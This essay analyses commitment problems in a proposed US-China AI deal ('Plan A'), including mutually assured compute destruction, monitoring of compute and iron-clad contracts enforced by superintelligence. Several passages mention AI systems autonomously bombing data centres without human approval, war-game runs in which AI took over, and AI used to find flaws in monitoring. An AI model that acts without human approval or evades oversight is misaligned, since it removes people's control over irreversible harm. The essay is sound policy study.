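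The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The same problem can arise between a government and its citizens. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo warns that people who lose their jobs to AI will also lose economic and political power. Voters who accept superintelligence in return for a yearly dividend might later be unable to make anyone pay it.

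Better information does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Powell points out that Britain became more certain during 1939 that it could not satisfy Hitler, which made it more willing to fight. Chinese inspectors allowed into American laboratories might likewise learn how little time Beijing had left to act.

For a deal to hold, what objectors receive today plus what they can enforce later must be at least as much as they would get by fighting. In the example they are 10 short, and any of these changes would close the gap:

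- Builders can pay 25 today instead of 15.
- Objectors can enforce 15 later instead of 5.
- Fighting would get objectors only 20 instead of 30.
- Power shifts more slowly.

Builders could make fighting less attractive by defending their data centres better, but objectors would then have to settle for 20. Objectors do better if power shifts more slowly, in two steps, and builders pay them before each step. Suppose development pauses halfway, when objectors could still get 17 by fighting and builders have earned enough to pay another 15. Builders can then match the 17 by paying 12 in cash on top of the 5 that objectors can enforce later. Adding the 15 paid today brings the total objectors can expect to 32, so they have no reason to fight at either point.

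### Payment, ownership and inspection

Payment in advance is the simplest remedy, but most of the builders' wealth would come from superintelligence, so they have the least to offer before it is built, when objectors most need the payment. The payment also has to survive the shift in power, since money in a bank is of little use if the builders can later seize the bank. Objectors could also break the deal by taking the payment and then fighting anyway. Builders would therefore want to pay in instalments, each made as objectors gave up some of their ability to fight.

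Objectors who hold shares and votes from the start don't depend on anyone's future generosity, but somebody still has to enforce their rights. Shareholders rely on courts, which rely on a government that can make companies obey. If superintelligence lets its owner defy that government, the shares may be no easier to enforce than a promise. Votes are most useful earlier, while their holders can still refuse to approve the next stage. The kill switches in MacAskill's proposed international project would back votes with physical power, as long as nobody could bypass them.

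Monitoring computing power can warn objectors that the balance of power is about to shift while they can still respond, though it doesn't compensate them. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on early warning signs, such as rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself, and slow or pause specified kinds of development when those signs appear. This helps only if objectors are still strong enough to insist on the slowdown or pause.

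Some concessions themselves shift power. Powell's example is the Munich crisis of 1938, where a concession over Czechoslovakia would affect each side's strength in later negotiations. America would make such a concession under Plan A. According to Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, America's share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Chinese companies could also read all the American research. If the deal then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win a race.

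These terms give China a reason to sign. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that they are also the terms Washington is most likely to reject, while Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes making the shift in power reversible. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the computing power that the other has built since signing, which should return both to roughly where they started. *Plan A* calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after mutually assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. In the example above, the scheme is meant to stop the objectors' 30 from shrinking to 5.

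Kokotajlo recommends combining two methods. New American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States, so either country could shut down the other's new chips by withholding the message. In case someone gets around the codes, each country would also build its new data centres within easy reach of the other's army, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If American troops moved in on the Chinese sites, the staff would presumably destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands. Kokotajlo thinks such a move would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting data centres just outside Washington.

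The host countries would receive money, jobs and perhaps part-ownership of the data centres. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might otherwise get little from AI. Hosts could also seize or destroy the machines on their soil, which Kokotajlo calls a huge concession to them. This would give them a way to enforce their share that most other recipients of AI's benefits would lack.

Canadians may be harder to persuade. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is a "soft target" for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't expect this to be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work, and Kokotajlo would look for another host. But any host could become a battlefield if the deal failed, so its payment would have to cover that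 risk.

### Would either government use it?

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could destroy each other's AI chips for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage by having everyone's destroyed. Beijing might also fear that an unstable American president would destroy China's chips on impulse. Kokotajlo replies that a country that destroys its rival's chips should expect to lose its own, so no government would do it over a tariff. It would be a last resort, and governments would settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

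That reply is strongest if both countries would lose about equally, but Davidson's figures suggest they wouldn't. Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in amounts that match what it had before the deal. If only those chips were left, China would drop from about half as much computing power as the United States to about a tenth. A collapse would therefore favor the United States in computing power, rather than China as the critic imagines, so Beijing has the better reason to fear coercion.

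Davidson worries more that neither government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, America doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same logic, China would leave American data centres alone because America would destroy Chinese ones in return, but Plan A needs China to be willing to attack if America breaks the deal. China could then destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or join the race with its own intact. Destroying them wouldn't help China win, because the Americans might already have copied their best models elsewhere. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy.

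Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous, and thinks it should be, so that governments would accept it only to prevent something worse. He also describes a scenario in which the threat might fail. A new American president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but aren't frightened enough to wreck their economies, so they let the companies go ahead. Kokotajlo still considers this a massive improvement on the present, because the world would have had several years of slower and more open research.

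Kokotajlo may be right about safety. But a government that signed mainly to avoid coming second would have restrained itself for years and then watched its rival go ahead. He answers that the government would destroy the chips if it expected the Americans to conquer the world. It would then have to judge what a superintelligent rival would do, with most of its own economy at stake.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat much easier to believe, but a false alarm could ruin both economies. Friedman already sees a similar danger in Plan A, because a country that fears losing vulnerable data centres might act first.

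### When a broken deal is worse than none

If neither side carries out the threat, Plan A could leave the world in more danger than before. It holds back improvements in software but lets companies keep building data centres. Davidson calls the result "dry tinder". The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A company that broke the rules could also immediately use every method that others had published and regulators had banned.

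How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would be without the deal. Someone who is almost certain that the race would kill everyone loses little if it goes faster. But for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a chip shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is supposed to prevent.

Davidson leans towards starting instead with a ban on new data centres and chip factories while software improves slowly. If that deal collapsed, anyone who wanted to race would first have to build more computing power. Governments could also switch to Plan A later, whereas few would agree to destroy existing data centres to switch the other way. Davidson concedes that better software is more likely than hardware to leak to hidden projects.

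Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but he has reasons for preferring his own. People can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Existing safety methods are also more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of familiar ones, and spare computing power would let companies use designs that are safer but less efficient. These are good arguments about alignment, but Davidson's version looks like a stronger answer to the commitment problem, because a country that breaks the deal has less computing power ready to use.

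### What inspectors can and cannot check

Governments could already find most of the hardware, but Kokotajlo points out that smuggled chips are harder to account for. If Beijing doesn't know where those chips are, it can't prove that it isn't using them, even if it is being honest.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project itself believes many essential systems don't exist yet. Core work on physical inspection, honest reporting, large-scale monitoring and preventing indirect leaks of information either hasn't started or isn't on track.

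Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to monitoring. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview puts the first monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion, and the addition to the price of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1–1%. Speed may be a bigger problem. Davidson points out that after several years of building data centres, an intelligence explosion could be over before inspectors noticed it. A government that wanted to cheat could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring. Kokotajlo's remedy is to publish research logs in real time so that rival companies can spot trouble at once, whereas monthly inspections would give a cheat a month to work undetected.

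Hidden projects would be the hardest violations to detect. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a hidden project less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America down whether or not the hidden project succeeded. Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's largest companies could probably do it in a few months. This makes a deal more urgent without making hidden projects easier to find.

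Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and would settle for making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that governments choose to comply. On present evidence, a limit on large data centres comes much closer to that standard than a limit on research.

### Detecting a breach and wanting to continue

A government can also openly leave an agreement, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, or suspend it, as Russia did with New START in 2023. Neither move took an inspector to detect. As Friedman puts it, monitoring can help show that a state has broken a rule, but it can't give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change.

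According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates a 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. One co-author puts the chance at 35–40% for the first five years. If both estimates describe the same kind of deal, a deal that survived the first five years would have only a 13–20% chance of failing in the next five. That range is optimistic, because by then both countries would have far more computing power to race with.

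The project has also run about ten role-playing exercises in which the players start from an informal agreement on something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average than exercises without such an agreement. But in roughly two of them, a new administration abandoned the restrictions after a few years, companies raced to superintelligence, and AI took over. Perfect monitoring would not have prevented this outcome, though so few games are weak evidence about real governments.

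Friedman would start with narrower agreements, including limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, notice periods before withdrawal and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Small steps also shift less power, so a government has less to gain by breaking its word. Kokotajlo has moved partly in this direction. He now wishes Plan A had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, because China would take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already accepted some of the burden. He suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that this rule might slow progress by 25% or 50%, and it would need no agreement with China.

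### Contracts that superintelligence could enforce

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine "iron-clad contracts" in their Forethought essay. Builders could make one by giving a superintelligent system control of their data centres and instructing it to make the promised payments even if the builders later changed their minds. *Introducing Plan A* describes a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, in which governments hand control of them around 2040 to AI that they are certain is aligned, so that no leader can launch them for no reason.

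In the example, such a system could make the builders' promise of 25 as good as cash. But objectors have to decide whether to fight before the system exists. Builders would first have to keep a promise to create it and write the agreed terms into it, and they would also have to succeed in making it follow them. Let p be the chance that all this happens. Objectors then receive 25 later with probability p and 5 otherwise, so they should accept only if

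15 + 25p + 5(1 − p) ≥ 30

which requires p to be at least one half. Many objectors would put it far lower, because they oppose superintelligence precisely on the grounds that nobody knows how to make it do as people intend.

Open research could raise their estimate by letting them see how builders were training the system. Less capable AI might also enforce simpler terms sooner, as Davidson's automatic bombing would. But the agreement was meant to give both sides time to solve the alignment problem, and they would have to trust this AI with the power to destroy their data centres before they had solved it.
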